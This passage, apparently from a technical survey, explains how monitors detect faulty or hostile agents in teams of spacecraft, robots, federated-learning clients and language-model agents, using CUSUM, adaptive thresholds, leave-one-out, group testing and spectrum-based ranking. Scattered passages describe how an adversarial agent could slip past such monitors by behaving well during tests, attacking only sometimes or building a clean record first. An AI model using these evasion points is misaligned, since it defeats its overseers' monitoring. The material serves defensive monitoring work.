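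When a simulated sensor started to read about 1.5 units too high, the single-reading test flagged it at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 15-reading test flagged it at the 0.3% threshold. A longer window gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to respond, and it can't fully make up for a noisy system. With more noise and a larger bias of 5 units, a 20-reading window exceeded only the 5% threshold, and a version that gave recent readings more weight exceeded only the 32% threshold.

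The time-averaged test that Gupta and colleagues apply to the team total raises an alarm when

∫ (H − H planned) dt ≥ c × t

where c is the set value and the integral runs from the start of the window to time t. If a constant gap g opens after t₀ seconds, the alarm comes c × t₀ / (g − c) seconds later. If g is twice c, a fault that begins an hour into the window takes another hour to detect. The longer the team has worked well, the slower the test becomes.

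Early in the window, noise causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose c is half the standard deviation of a single reading. One reading exceeds c by chance 31% of the time. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation one tenth as large, so c is five standard deviations away and the average almost never exceeds it by chance. A constant c therefore produces most of its false alarms at the start of the window and its longest delays at the end.

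The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids the growing delay by discarding evidence of good performance. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, describes a sum that starts at zero and accumulates deviations larger than a reference value k. The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. For single readings, the formula is

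S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z is the signed difference between the residual and its normal mean, in standard deviations. Designers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects shifts in the other direction.

In the invented run below, k is 0.5 and h is 5. Starting at the fifth reading, a fault raises the mean of z from 0 to about 1.

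| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

The alarm comes at reading 13, the ninth since the fault began. No reading reached three standard deviations, so a fixed threshold at that level would have raised no alarm in this run.

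Statisticians compare such tests by their average run length, which is the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long for a sound system and short for a faulty one. JMP gives these values for the two tests:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limit of 3 | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fault) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
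| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast and also raises fewer false alarms. SigmaXL, a second software supplier, confirms the figures. Its *Average Run Length (ARL)* derives the 370 by dividing one by the 0.27% chance of a false alarm, and the company gives 465.44 and 10.38 for the same CUSUM settings.

CUSUM loses this advantage when the fault is large. With a shift of four standard deviations, the fixed limit raises an alarm at the first reading 84% of the time, compared with 7% for CUSUM. One reading usually adds about 3.5 to the CUSUM sum, which must exceed 5 to raise an alarm.

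The standard settings also raise too many false alarms for a team. With 20 agents checked each minute, a run length of 465 means about 62 false alarms a day. According to the SAS software manual, designers can choose h and k to get the run lengths they want with and without a shift. By Siegmund's approximation, a common formula for these run lengths, an h of about 9.1 reduces the team's false alarms to one a day. CUSUM then detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 18 minutes, while the fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate takes 20 hours.

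If a fault may be present from the first reading, for example after a restart, the designer can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.38 readings to 6.35. The average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

All these run lengths assume independent readings. If readings are correlated, a chance deviation can last for many of them, and CUSUM adds it up as though it were a fault. In the simulated running robot that Greenberg and Mannor tested, rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. A designer with such data has to model the correlation or set h from recorded runs.

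### Adaptive thresholds

The tests so far assume that when no agent is faulty, the residuals vary by the same amount throughout the task, but in an inspection this amount changes. A spacecraft with a small pointing error loses a lot of information over an unmapped surface but almost none over a well-mapped one. Patel and Raj list the need for careful threshold tuning as a limitation of their method and leave adaptive thresholds for future work.

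A monitor can adapt its threshold by dividing each residual by the noise expected at that moment, as the progress monitor by Cline and colleagues does. A fixed limit on the scaled residual then acts as a moving limit on the original one. A monitor can also re-estimate the mean and standard deviation from recent readings, although these estimates may then follow a slow drift and hide it.

Gupta and colleagues instead base the limit on the effect of a small fault. When the central computer assigns the orbits, it looks for a set of visible points, other than the expected one, that would change a spacecraft's contribution Hᵢ by the smallest amount above zero. If d is that smallest change, their formula simplifies to

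threshold = d / |expected change in Hᵢ|

The residual has the same denominator, because it equals the gap between the actual and expected Hᵢ divided by the expected change. The denominators cancel, so the monitor raises an alarm when

|actual Hᵢ − expected Hᵢ| > d

This removes the ratio metric's weakness when a spacecraft is expected to make little progress, because a small expected change now inflates the threshold by the same factor as the residual. The two effects cancel exactly only if both formulas use the same previous value of Hᵢ. The central computer calculates the thresholds in advance, so the two values may differ once a spacecraft has left its plan.

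With thousands of points, checking every possible set would take too long. The central computer therefore picks the point with the highest remaining variance and simulates aiming the camera at 10 random targets near it. It calculates the change in Hᵢ for each target and uses the smallest change as d.

The smallest of a few random changes is usually larger than the smallest possible change, so using too few samples sets the limit too high and causes misses. Suppose random pointings change Hᵢ by 0 to 4 units, with all values equally likely. The smallest of n samples then averages 4/(n + 1) units. The table shows how often a sound spacecraft would exceed that average limit when measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 units.

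| Random pointings | Average limit, in units of Hᵢ | Sound readings above that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.36 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 84% |

With three samples, the monitor would usually miss a 0.7-unit fault. With 100, it would catch that fault but also flag healthy spacecraft at most readings. Gupta and colleagues warn about the misses and suggest controlling how far the random pointings may stray from the target. Taking more samples without that control would cause more false alarms. The smallest possible change might come from a single barely visible point, so an exact search could put the threshold close to zero. That would bring back the rule that any residual above zero counts as a fault, which the adaptive threshold was meant to replace.

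The designer can't use the limit to set a false-alarm rate because the formula for d contains no noise term. The limit depends instead on the size of a small fault and on which samples happen to be drawn. A limit based on noise controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular fault. Gupta and colleagues add that thresholds for sensor faults depend on the hardware, which their method does not yet account for.

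### The four spacecraft simulations

Gupta and colleagues tested the adaptive threshold with 10 random pointings in four simulated cases.

| Fault | Start | Faulty spacecraft | Outcome | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator fault that disturbs the orbit | 400 s | 2 and 4 | Both flagged | 200 s on average |
| Actuator fault that misaligns the instruments | 0 s | 2, 4 and 5 | All flagged | 200 s on average |
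| Sensor fault | 0 s | 1 and 2 | Both flagged | 180 s on average |
| Actuator fault that misaligns the instruments | 200 s | 2 and 5 | 2 flagged, 5 never flagged | 1,100 s for spacecraft 2 |

The detector found eight of the nine faulty spacecraft, with no reported false alarms in the first three cases. The delays are less certain because the paper's text and summary table disagree. In the second case, the text describes the detection as immediate. In the third, the 180-second delay applies only to spacecraft 2. In the last case, 1,100 seconds appears once as the delay and once as the time of detection, measured from the start of the run. If the latter is correct, the delay was 900 seconds.

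The chapter's conclusion is more favourable than these results. According to it, the method consistently detected faults within 100 to 200 seconds and kept false alarms below 2%. The last case clearly contradicts the claim about detection time, and in the first case spacecraft 4 took 300 seconds. The conclusion also links the claim to simulations of one, two and four spacecraft, but the runs with those formations had no threshold, so they could not produce a detection delay.

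Gupta and colleagues also don't show the count behind the 2% false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms, it takes about 150 independent trials to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. The four runs included only 11 sound spacecraft in total, if each run had five spacecraft. Counting every reading separately would give a larger number, but successive readings from one spacecraft are not independent.

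Each spacecraft sends its contributions only after two orbits, so the operators would learn of a fault long after the residual crosses the threshold. In the first case, spacecraft 4's residual crossed the threshold at 700 seconds, but the central computer would not have the data for roughly another 10,000 seconds. Each spacecraft could run the comparison on board, since its prediction and threshold are ready when it receives its orbit. That would work for a broken thruster, but an intruder could suppress the alarm.

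### Repeated judgements of the same agent

A threshold that is reasonable for one reading may be far too strict for a whole mission. Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) encountered this problem in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, with robots that spread out to monitor an area. Each robot normally moves towards the middle of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. An antagonist, their term for a hostile robot, instead heads for a particular spot to take control of it, and the others move away to avoid covering the same ground.

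Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network on about 37,000 movements from simulated normal runs. The network estimates how likely each movement is, given the positions of the other robots and the edges of the area. This is again a local check, because it scores one robot's movements. The training needed no examples of hostile behaviour, and they set the threshold using 100 more normal runs.

The simplest rule flags a robot as soon as the likelihood of any one of its movements falls below a limit. If each movement of a sound robot independently has a 5% chance of falling below the limit, the chance of wrongly flagging the robot is 40% after 10 movements and 92% after 50, the maximum number of movements in a simulated run. The rule caught many antagonists but also flagged too many sound robots.

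A second rule counts the unlikely movements and uses the binomial distribution to judge whether there are too many. In 20 movements, a normal robot should make about one unlikely movement. The chance of exactly three is 6% and of exactly four 1.3%, so with a 5% limit the rule flags a robot at four. Because the rule uses the probability of exactly the observed number, it can also flag a robot for making too few in longer runs. After 59 movements, the chance of making none falls below 5%, so the rule would flag a robot that made none. Using the probability of the observed number or more would avoid this.

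Counting also ignores how unlikely each movement was. This matters for a spoofing antagonist, which broadcasts false positions while it drives to its target and then reveals its true position. The other robots see one impossible jump among many normal movements, and the binomial rule counts the jump as a single unlikely movement.

The third rule averages the log-likelihood over all movements so far, so one extreme value has a large effect. In the validation data, the log-likelihood averaged about 5.8. If 19 movements score 5.8 and one jump scores −50, the average drops to 3.0. In simulation, this was the only rule that kept false alarms among normal robots below the intended 5%, and it detected at least 80% of each type of antagonist.

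Wenger and colleagues also ran 206 trials with real robots and found slightly lower detection rates. The smaller test area shortened the spoofing robots' jumps, and the averaging rule missed some of them. The simplest rule was better at catching spoofers in these trials, and the shorter runs gave it fewer chances to flag a normal robot.

Averaging has the same weakness as the time-averaged test on H, because good behaviour can outweigh bad. In one run, the detector correctly flagged an antagonist early, then cleared it after a series of normal movements. An antagonist could also build up a good record before it attacks. That record would not offset the attack in a CUSUM on the same values, because the sum cannot fall below zero. The sum would still shrink once the attack ended, so the monitor should keep a record of past alarms.

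### Choosing a threshold

The designer first measures how much the residual varies in recorded or simulated runs with no faulty or adversarial agent. If it varies by about the same amount throughout, a fixed limit or a CUSUM is enough. If the variation changes with the phase of the task, the designer should adapt the threshold by dividing each residual by the variation expected in that phase before applying either test.

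The choice between those two tests depends on the size and duration of the expected fault. A fixed limit suits sudden faults of three standard deviations or more, including brief ones, while CUSUM suits smaller faults that last. To catch both kinds, a monitor can run both tests, with each limit set higher to keep the combined false alarm rate acceptable.

The designer then bases the limit on how many false alarms the operators can handle. One way is to replay the sound runs, note the highest value that any agent reaches in each, and set the limit so that only an acceptable share of runs exceed it. If five of 100 runs exceed the limit, about 5% of future sound runs should produce a false alarm. This method accounts for the number of agents, the number of readings and any correlation between them, as long as future runs resemble the recorded ones.

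Finally, the designer can check the chosen limit against the smallest fault worth catching. If that fault changes the residual by less than the limit, a single reading will usually miss it. The designer then has to combine more readings, improve the prediction, or lower the limit and accept more false alarms.

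## Finding the agent when only the total is visible

Dividing H among the spacecraft requires a cost function of known form and a report from each spacecraft. Many teams have neither. A team of language models may produce only a pass or a fail, and no formula can divide that result among the models. But the monitor can change which agents take part, run the task again and see how the result changes. If the team does better whenever one agent is absent, that agent is the likely culprit.

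### Leaving out one agent at a time

The simplest version runs the task once without each agent. If G is the team's result and higher is better, the leave-one-out difference for agent i is

G(all) − G(all but i)

In the example with five spacecraft, craft 2's badly pointed camera left the team with a total of 34. Removing craft 2 lowers the total to 32, a difference of 2, while removing any other craft lowers it to 26, a difference of 8. An agent that harms the team's result has a negative difference. Suppose a sound team passes a task 90% of the time, but a team of seven passes only 50% because agent 5 corrupts some of the work. Removing agent 5 raises the pass rate to 90%, a difference of −40 percentage points, while removing any other agent leaves it at 50%.

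Testing the team with each agent removed in turn takes one extra run per agent, or more if the results are noisy. With seven agents and ten runs without each, the total is 70 runs. If the monitor flags the agent whose absence gives the most passes, it correctly flags agent 5 about 87% of the time.

The method fails when one agent covers for another. Suppose A and B can each do a job worth 6 units, and C does a separate job worth 4. If A breaks down, B still does the shared job, and the total stays at 10.

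| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, all sound | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, A broken | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Shapley value, all sound | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Shapley value, A broken | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If agents A and B can each cover for the other, A's leave-one-out difference is zero whether or not A works. When A fails, only B's difference changes, because the team now needs B. A monitor that looks for deviations from normal would therefore flag B, the healthy agent.

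Two harmful agents can hide each other in the same way. If agents 2 and 5 can each spoil the result alone, removing only one of them leaves the result spoiled, so both differences are zero. The monitor would have to remove agents in pairs, and a team of seven has 21 possible pairs.

The Shapley value, from game theory, solves the problem of cover by measuring what an agent adds to every possible subteam, not just to the full one. For a team of N agents, it is

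SV(i) = sum over subteams S without i of [G(S with i) − G(S)] / [N × C(N−1, |S|)]

where C(N−1, |S|) is the number of subteams of the same size as S. In effect, the formula averages the agent's gains within each size of subteam and then averages across the sizes. When all three agents are sound, A adds 6 units working alone, 6 if it joins C, nothing if it joins B, and nothing if it joins both. The averages for the three sizes are 6, 3 and 0, so A's Shapley value is 3. It drops to 0 when A breaks.

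Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, list the properties that make this a standard measure of fairness. The values add up to the whole team's result, an agent that never adds anything gets zero, and two agents that always add the same amount get the same value. But the method needs a run for every subteam, and seven agents form 127 subteams, while 20 form more than a million.

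Jaramillo Velez and colleagues base one of their scores on a substitute for the Shapley value that needs fewer runs. It averages the leave-one-out difference and what the agent adds when it works alone, which takes two runs per agent. In the example, it gives exactly the Shapley values, both before and after A breaks. However, it ignores all subteams of intermediate size. If a task needs any two of three agents, no agent can do it alone and none is indispensable, so the substitute gives all three agents zero.

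### Testing agents in overlapping groups

If only one agent is bad, testing groups takes far fewer runs than removing agents one by one. Suppose seven agents are numbered from 1 to 7 in binary, so that 5 becomes 101, meaning 4 + 1. Each of the three digit positions defines a group of four agents, those with a 1 in that position.

| Group | Members | Result if agent 5 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Digit worth 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Fails |
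| Digit worth 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | Passes |
| Digit worth 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Fails |

The monitor adds the values of the groups that fail to get the number of the bad agent. Here the sum is 4 + 1, so agent 5 is bad. If all three groups pass, no agent is bad. Three runs have eight possible outcomes, one for each of the seven agents and one for the case where none is bad.

That efficiency makes the method vulnerable to error when more than one agent is bad or when results are noisy. If agents 1 and 4 are both bad, the same two groups fail and the monitor flags agent 5, which is sound. To see the effect of noise, suppose that a sound group passes 90% of the time and a group with the bad agent passes 50% of the time. If agent 5 is bad and each group runs once, the chance of getting the right pattern is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 22.5%. The monitor is equally likely to reach each of three wrong results, which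 are flagging agent 1, flagging agent 4, and finding every agent sound.

The monitor can identify the bad agent more reliably by repeating the runs. If it runs each group ten times and counts seven passes or fewer as a failure, a group with the bad agent fails 94.5% of the time and a sound group passes 93.0% of the time. The monitor then identifies agent 5 in about 83% of cases with 30 runs, while leave-one-out used 70 runs to reach 87%. With 23 runs per group, or 69 in total, and 16 passes or fewer counted as a failure, the monitor identifies agent 5 in 96% of cases.

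When no agent is bad, the same procedure with ten runs per group has only an 80% chance of passing all three groups, so it flags a sound agent one time in five. Testing groups therefore makes sense only after a detector has raised an alarm on the full team.

### Group testing with hidden updates

In federated learning, each client (a device or an organisation such as a hospital) sends the server an update that can reveal the client's training data. Federated systems therefore often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates. This also hides a client that trains on false labels.

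In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) applied group testing to this problem. They assigned 15 clients to eight overlapping groups of four, and the server received the sum of each group's updates. Four groups would be enough to find one bad client if the tests were perfect, but they wanted to find up to five with imperfect tests. They therefore took the groups from an error-correcting code, a scheme for repairing garbled messages in which extra checks make up for wrong ones.

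In FedGT, the server tests each group's model on 100 labelled examples. It then sorts the groups into clusters with similar accuracy and similar model weights, and treats the cluster with the best average accuracy as clean. It uses the pattern of results to calculate how likely each client is to be malicious, assuming that 5% of the tests are wrong. One version of FedGT estimates how many clients are malicious and removes that number, starting with those most likely to be malicious. The other removes every client whose likelihood passes a threshold.

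In one experiment, malicious clients labelled pictures of horses as deer in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Xhemrishi and colleagues compared FedGT with RFA, a method that combines updates by a kind of median and doesn't identify which clients are malicious. Five of the 15 clients were malicious, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Defence | Horses classified as deer | Overall accuracy |
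|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| RFA | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number removed | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, likelihood threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Server knows the malicious clients | 3.7% | 80.5% |

The threshold version nearly eliminated the attack, but it also removed sound clients, and overall accuracy was lower than with no defence. FedGT also had less of an advantage when the attackers shifted every label to damage the model as a whole. Such updates are easy enough to spot that RFA reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 76.8% and 71.7% for the two versions of FedGT.

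The group tests were least reliable on a skin-image dataset, where the clients had very different data. In the experiment with targeted mislabelling, 19.5% of the tests gave the wrong answer, about four times the assumed rate. Some non-malicious clients had such unusual data that their updates made the shared model worse, and the test could not distinguish them from attackers. With five malicious clients, balanced accuracy (the average over all types of lesion) was 54.9% with the threshold version and 60.3% without any defence.

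FedGT also gives up some privacy. The server can add and subtract the sums it receives, so if one group contained clients 1 to 4 and another contained clients 1 to 3, it could work out client 4's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose groups so that every such combination still mixes updates from at least four clients. Each client is therefore as well hidden as it would be in a secure sum of four clients, rather than all 15. In a larger test with 30 clients in 12 groups of six, each client was hidden among six.

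The method also needs some groups without a malicious member. If five of the 15 clients are malicious, the chance that they contaminate all eight groups is at most 20%. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that the server would flag every client if all groups failed. But their test can't fail every group, because it always treats the best cluster as clean. If every group is contaminated, the least damaged groups pass, and the malicious clients in them may stay in the team.

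### Regrouping every round

FedGT's experiments ran the group tests in a single round of training. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the clients into new groups of three every round and keeps a running score for each client. All three members of a group lose a point if their combined update lowers the global model's accuracy by more than a set amount, and gain a point if it raises accuracy by more than that amount. (The paper prints −1 for the second case in one place, but its explanation requires +1.) The server removes a client whose score falls too low.

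The scheme works because a client that always attacks loses a point every round, while an honest client loses one only when it is grouped with an attacker. The reported percentages fit a test with 37 malicious clients and 113 honest ones, in which an honest client would share a group with at least one attacker in 44% of rounds. If every client in such a group loses a point, an attacker reaches −6 after six rounds, while an honest client has a 0.7% chance of doing so.

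Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on four image datasets. With a threshold of 6, presumably meaning a score of −6, it found every malicious client and wrongly removed 0% to 4.4% of the honest ones. With a threshold of 4, it wrongly removed up to 10.6% of honest clients. They recommend 6 based on these same experiments, so performance on new data could be worse.

They also assumed that malicious clients attack in every round. Suppose all 37 attack in only one round out of three, and groups without an attack that round always gain a point. An attacker's score would then rise by about 0.13 points per round on average, and the server would usually keep the attacker.

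Privacy is weaker than in FedGT, since the server gets sums over three clients. The system also stores encrypted updates so that the server can later remove a malicious client's influence from the model. To do this, it decrypts the past updates of any client it has flagged, so a false alarm exposes an honest client's private updates.

Other work avoids forming groups. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes a cryptographic scheme in which the server learns how far apart the clients' updates are, but not the updates themselves, and then selects the clients that appear sound. The scheme compares the agents with one another and does not use the team's result.

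Jaramillo Velez and colleagues keep the full secure sum over all clients, without splitting them into smaller groups. Each client knows its own update, so it can subtract that update from the total and compute its own leave-one-out difference. But the server has to trust each client's report about itself. Their second score, Everybody-Else, therefore uses reports from the other clients. Each client reports how much the rest of the team achieves with and without it. A client's score is the sum of everyone else's reports, rescaled so that all scores add up to the value of the model.

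The rescaling lets a client raise its share by lying. If three clients each report 6, each gets a third of the total. If client 1 falsely reports 0, its own sum is still 12 but the other two drop to 6, so its share rises to a half. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues report that both of their scores improve detection of misbehaviour in tests on medical images and CIFAR-10. However, their guarantees assume that clients train honestly, act independently and lie only about scores, so they don't cover an attacker who also corrupts the training.

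### Ranking agents by the runs in which they took part

In some teams, the set of agents that act varies from run to run without any intervention. A group of language models may use a web searcher in one attempt at a task and a programmer in the next. The monitor can record which agents acted in each run and look for those that appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

Software engineers use the same idea to find bugs. de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, survey methods that record which parts of a program run during each test, a record known as the program's spectrum. A formula then gives each part a suspicion score. Suppose there are F failed runs and P passed runs, and an agent took part in f of the failed ones and p of the passed ones. Three common formulas are

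Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Kulczynski2 = ½ × (f/F + f/(f + p))

In the invented example below, a team attempts the same task ten times, fails four times and passes six times.

| Agent | Failed runs | Passed runs | Ochiai | Tarantula | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Web searcher | 4 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Programmer | 2 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
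| File reader | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Ochiai and Kulczynski2 both rank the web searcher first. Tarantula ranks the file reader first based on a single run, because it gives the maximum score to anything that occurs only in failures. The planner took part in every run, so its presence can't be used to tell whether it is at fault. To judge the planner, the monitor has to record its individual actions, such as which plan it chose.

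*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to teams of language models. Its system, FAMAS, starts from one failed run and repeats the task 20 times. A language model converts the logs into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups descriptions that mean the same thing. In the paper's main example, a web searcher used a poor search phrase and got the wrong results. The team later tried the search again and did it just as badly. Other failed runs often included the same search, while successful runs usually used a better one.

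FAMAS ranks the actions by a Kulczynski2 score, modified to allow for agents that are rarely active and to give extra weight to actions that recur within the original failed run. At the setting Ge and colleagues use, a second occurrence in the failed run multiplies an action's score by 7.6. This weighting suits failures in which a team keeps repeating its mistake, but it could also push a harmless routine action to the top.

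FAMAS was tested on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs for which human experts had identified the agent and action responsible. Only the top-ranked answer counted, and a tie counted as a miss.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Best result from a language model reading the log | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| FAMAS with plain Tarantula | 2.7% | 2.2% |
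| FAMAS with plain Ochiai | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

The second row combines the best figures from six ways of having a model read the log. For both figures, the model also had the correct answer to the task. FAMAS leads that row by about six of the 184 cases in naming the agent, which is too few to show that it is better. Its lead in naming the action is more convincing, though Ge and colleagues tested different settings on the same benchmark and chose one of the best.

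Tarantula's poor result shows how much the method depends on having some successful runs. If every attempt fails, Tarantula gives a score of 1 to everything that occurred, so all the agents tie. The other formulas then rank agents by how often they occur in failures, which would put the planner at the top alongside the web searcher.

FAMAS took 105 minutes per failure on average, and 248 minutes for the more complex teams. Repeating the task and processing the logs took most of that time. With only five repeats, it still identified the right agent in 54% of cases and the right action in 25%, so a designer could save much of the time for a small loss of accuracy.

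A high score shows only that an agent is associated with failure. If a team calls on a repair agent whenever something has gone wrong, that agent will appear mostly in failed runs and score highly even if it caused none of the failures. Leave-one-out and group testing avoid this problem because the monitor decides which agents take part. Companies rarely use spectrum methods, and De Souza and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested them on small programs with a single bug, while real programs contain an unknown number of bugs that can interact.

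### What the runs cost and when they are valid

The table compares the number of runs needed beyond those of the full team. The last column gives the number when each line-up is repeated ten times to allow for noise.

| Method | Extra runs for N agents | For 7 agents | For 7 agents, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | N | 7 | 70 |
| Leave one out, plus each agent alone | 2N | 14 | 140 |
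| Shapley value | 2^N − 2 | 126 | 1,260 |
| Group testing for one bad agent | log₂(N + 1), rounded up | 3 | 30 |
| Spectrum analysis, as in FAMAS | 5 to 20 in the tests, whatever N is | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 |

The resources needed for a run vary greatly between systems. In federated learning, the server can combine the same updates in different ways without any new training, and FedGT's test round needed only about twice the communication of an ordinary round. A run with the spacecraft takes about three hours, so 30 runs would take almost four days. The runs would also not be comparable, because each inspection improves the map and leaves less for the next one to do. The operators would have to repeat the task in simulation, which can reveal a fault only if the simulation includes it.

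All these methods also assume that a smaller team can do the task. If the team has only one programmer, removing it makes every run fail, so the leave-one-out difference measures how important the programmer is, not whether it is faulty. One solution is to replace the agent with a trusted substitute. Spectrum analysis similarly needs some runs to succeed without the suspect agent or action. Every formula gives the same score to two agents that always take part together.

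Finally, the agent has to behave the same way in the tests as in normal service, which a broken camera does but an attacker may not. In FedGT's experiments the group test took place in the first or fifth round, so a client that waited until the sixth to attack would have passed it. SMTFL avoids this problem by using the real training rounds as its tests.

An agent that misbehaves at random is also hard to catch. If agent 5 corrupts the work in only one run out of ten, its groups pass 86% of the time instead of 90%. The monitor would need nearly 400 runs per group to detect that difference with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate.

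## Local checks and how they compare

Removing agents and rerunning the task takes time, and an attacker can behave well during the test. A monitor that can observe each agent can instead compare that agent's behaviour with what a sound agent would do in the same situation. Designers have derived this expected behaviour from the laws of motion, neighbouring agents, the team's plan, and models trained on normal runs.

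### Predicting a neighbour's next position

The classic local check uses an observer, which in control engineering means a program that runs a model of a system alongside the real one. The observer predicts the next state and computes the residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the measurement. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement, so that an error in the starting estimate dies out.

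Suppose a robot is at 10 metres and moves at 2 metres per second. The observer predicts that it will be at 12 metres one second later. If the measured position is 12.9 metres, the residual is 0.9 metres. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the residual is 4.5 standard deviations, which is enough for an alarm.

The correction step can also hide a fault. Suppose the observer corrects half of each gap, and the position sensor on a parked robot starts to read 1 metre too high. The residuals are then 1, 0.5, 0.25 metres and so on, because the estimate moves towards the false reading. The monitor can catch this fault only in the first few readings. But a fault that keeps accelerating the robot, such as a stuck thruster, leaves a lasting residual.

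*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2024) uses observers to protect robots in formation. Each robot accelerates towards its assigned place relative to its neighbours and brakes in proportion to its speed. Robot A therefore needs to know where robot B's neighbours are to predict how B will move, and the robots pass this information on. Robot A runs one observer for all robots within two links of it and tests a separate residual for each direct neighbour. If a residual exceeds its threshold, A cuts the link to that neighbour.

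The threshold starts high and falls over time, because the starting estimates are poor and the influence of robots further away takes time to fade. In a simulation with 84 robots, nine of them malicious, the threshold after t seconds was 10e^(−t) + 0.95. When the robots knew only about their direct neighbours, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani raised it to 30e^(−0.1t) + 1.5. Ten seconds into the run, the two thresholds were 0.95 and 12.5, so robots with less information had to tolerate residuals about 13 times as large. The sound robots still reached agreement, but performance was worse.

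In a smaller simulation, two of eight robots applied a steadily growing push. The healthy robots cut their links to both within 5.7 seconds, even though the network switched between two layouts every half second and links dropped out at random. On the same problem, an algorithm in which each robot ignores its neighbours' most extreme values failed to bring the healthy robots together. That algorithm is guaranteed to work on that network with only one attacker.

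The observer has to reset part of its estimate whenever the set of robots within two links changes. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani warn that frequent changes would keep the residuals in their unreliable starting phase and seriously weaken detection. An attacker who can jam radio links could exploit this.

Observers that share data also spread faults. In the vehicle network of Doostmohammadian and Rabiee, each automated vehicle uses its neighbours' sensor readings, so one bad reading changes the residuals of healthy vehicles too. They choose the correction gains to limit this effect. With their parameter ε set to 0.2, a fault that adds 5 units to the faulty vehicle's residual adds at most 1 unit to a neighbour's. However, the limit covers only the direct effect of the current reading, not noise or the errors spread by earlier bad readings, so a healthy vehicle can still have the largest residual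 if the fault is small.

### How well connected the network must be

Some teams have to agree on a value, such as a meeting point or a clock speed. In a consensus network, each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values until all the values match. This procedure has no protection against a bad agent. If one agent holds its value at 10 and ignores everyone else, the whole team ends up at 10.

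Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, worked out when a sound agent can identify the bad ones from its neighbours' broadcasts alone. This depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network, and also equals the number of separate routes available between every pair of agents. A line of agents has a connectivity of 1, because removing any agent from the middle splits it, and a ring has a connectivity of 2.

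Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish between faulty agents, which know nothing about the network or each other's faults, and malicious agents, which know the state of the whole network and can work together. Identifying k faulty agents requires a network connectivity of k + 1, while identifying k malicious agents requires 2k + 1.

A ring of six agents shows why malicious agents require more routes. Agent 1 hears only agents 2 and 6, so everything it knows about agents 3, 4 and 5 comes through those two. Suppose agent 2 is malicious and broadcasts exactly the values it would send if agents 3, 4 and 5 had started from different numbers. Agent 6 broadcasts values that fit the true starting numbers. The two accounts conflict, but each is consistent on its own, so agent 1 can't tell which neighbor is lying.

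A third route would show which agent is lying. More generally, if k agents are lying, another k agents may look equally suspicious, and together these two groups can block 2k routes. With 2k + 1 routes, at least one avoids both groups, and its data can agree with only one explanation of which group is lying.

A merely faulty agent doesn't produce such a convincing false account, because it would have to broadcast a precise sequence that depends on the state of the network. In the mathematical model, the probability that a random fault does this is zero. The network still needs a route around each fault. In a line of three agents, agent 1 receives values only from agent 2. If those values go wrong, agent 2 may be faulty, or it may have averaged in bad values from agent 3. In a ring, a fault in agent 3 reaches agent 1 from both sides, in a pattern that a fault in agent 2 would not produce.

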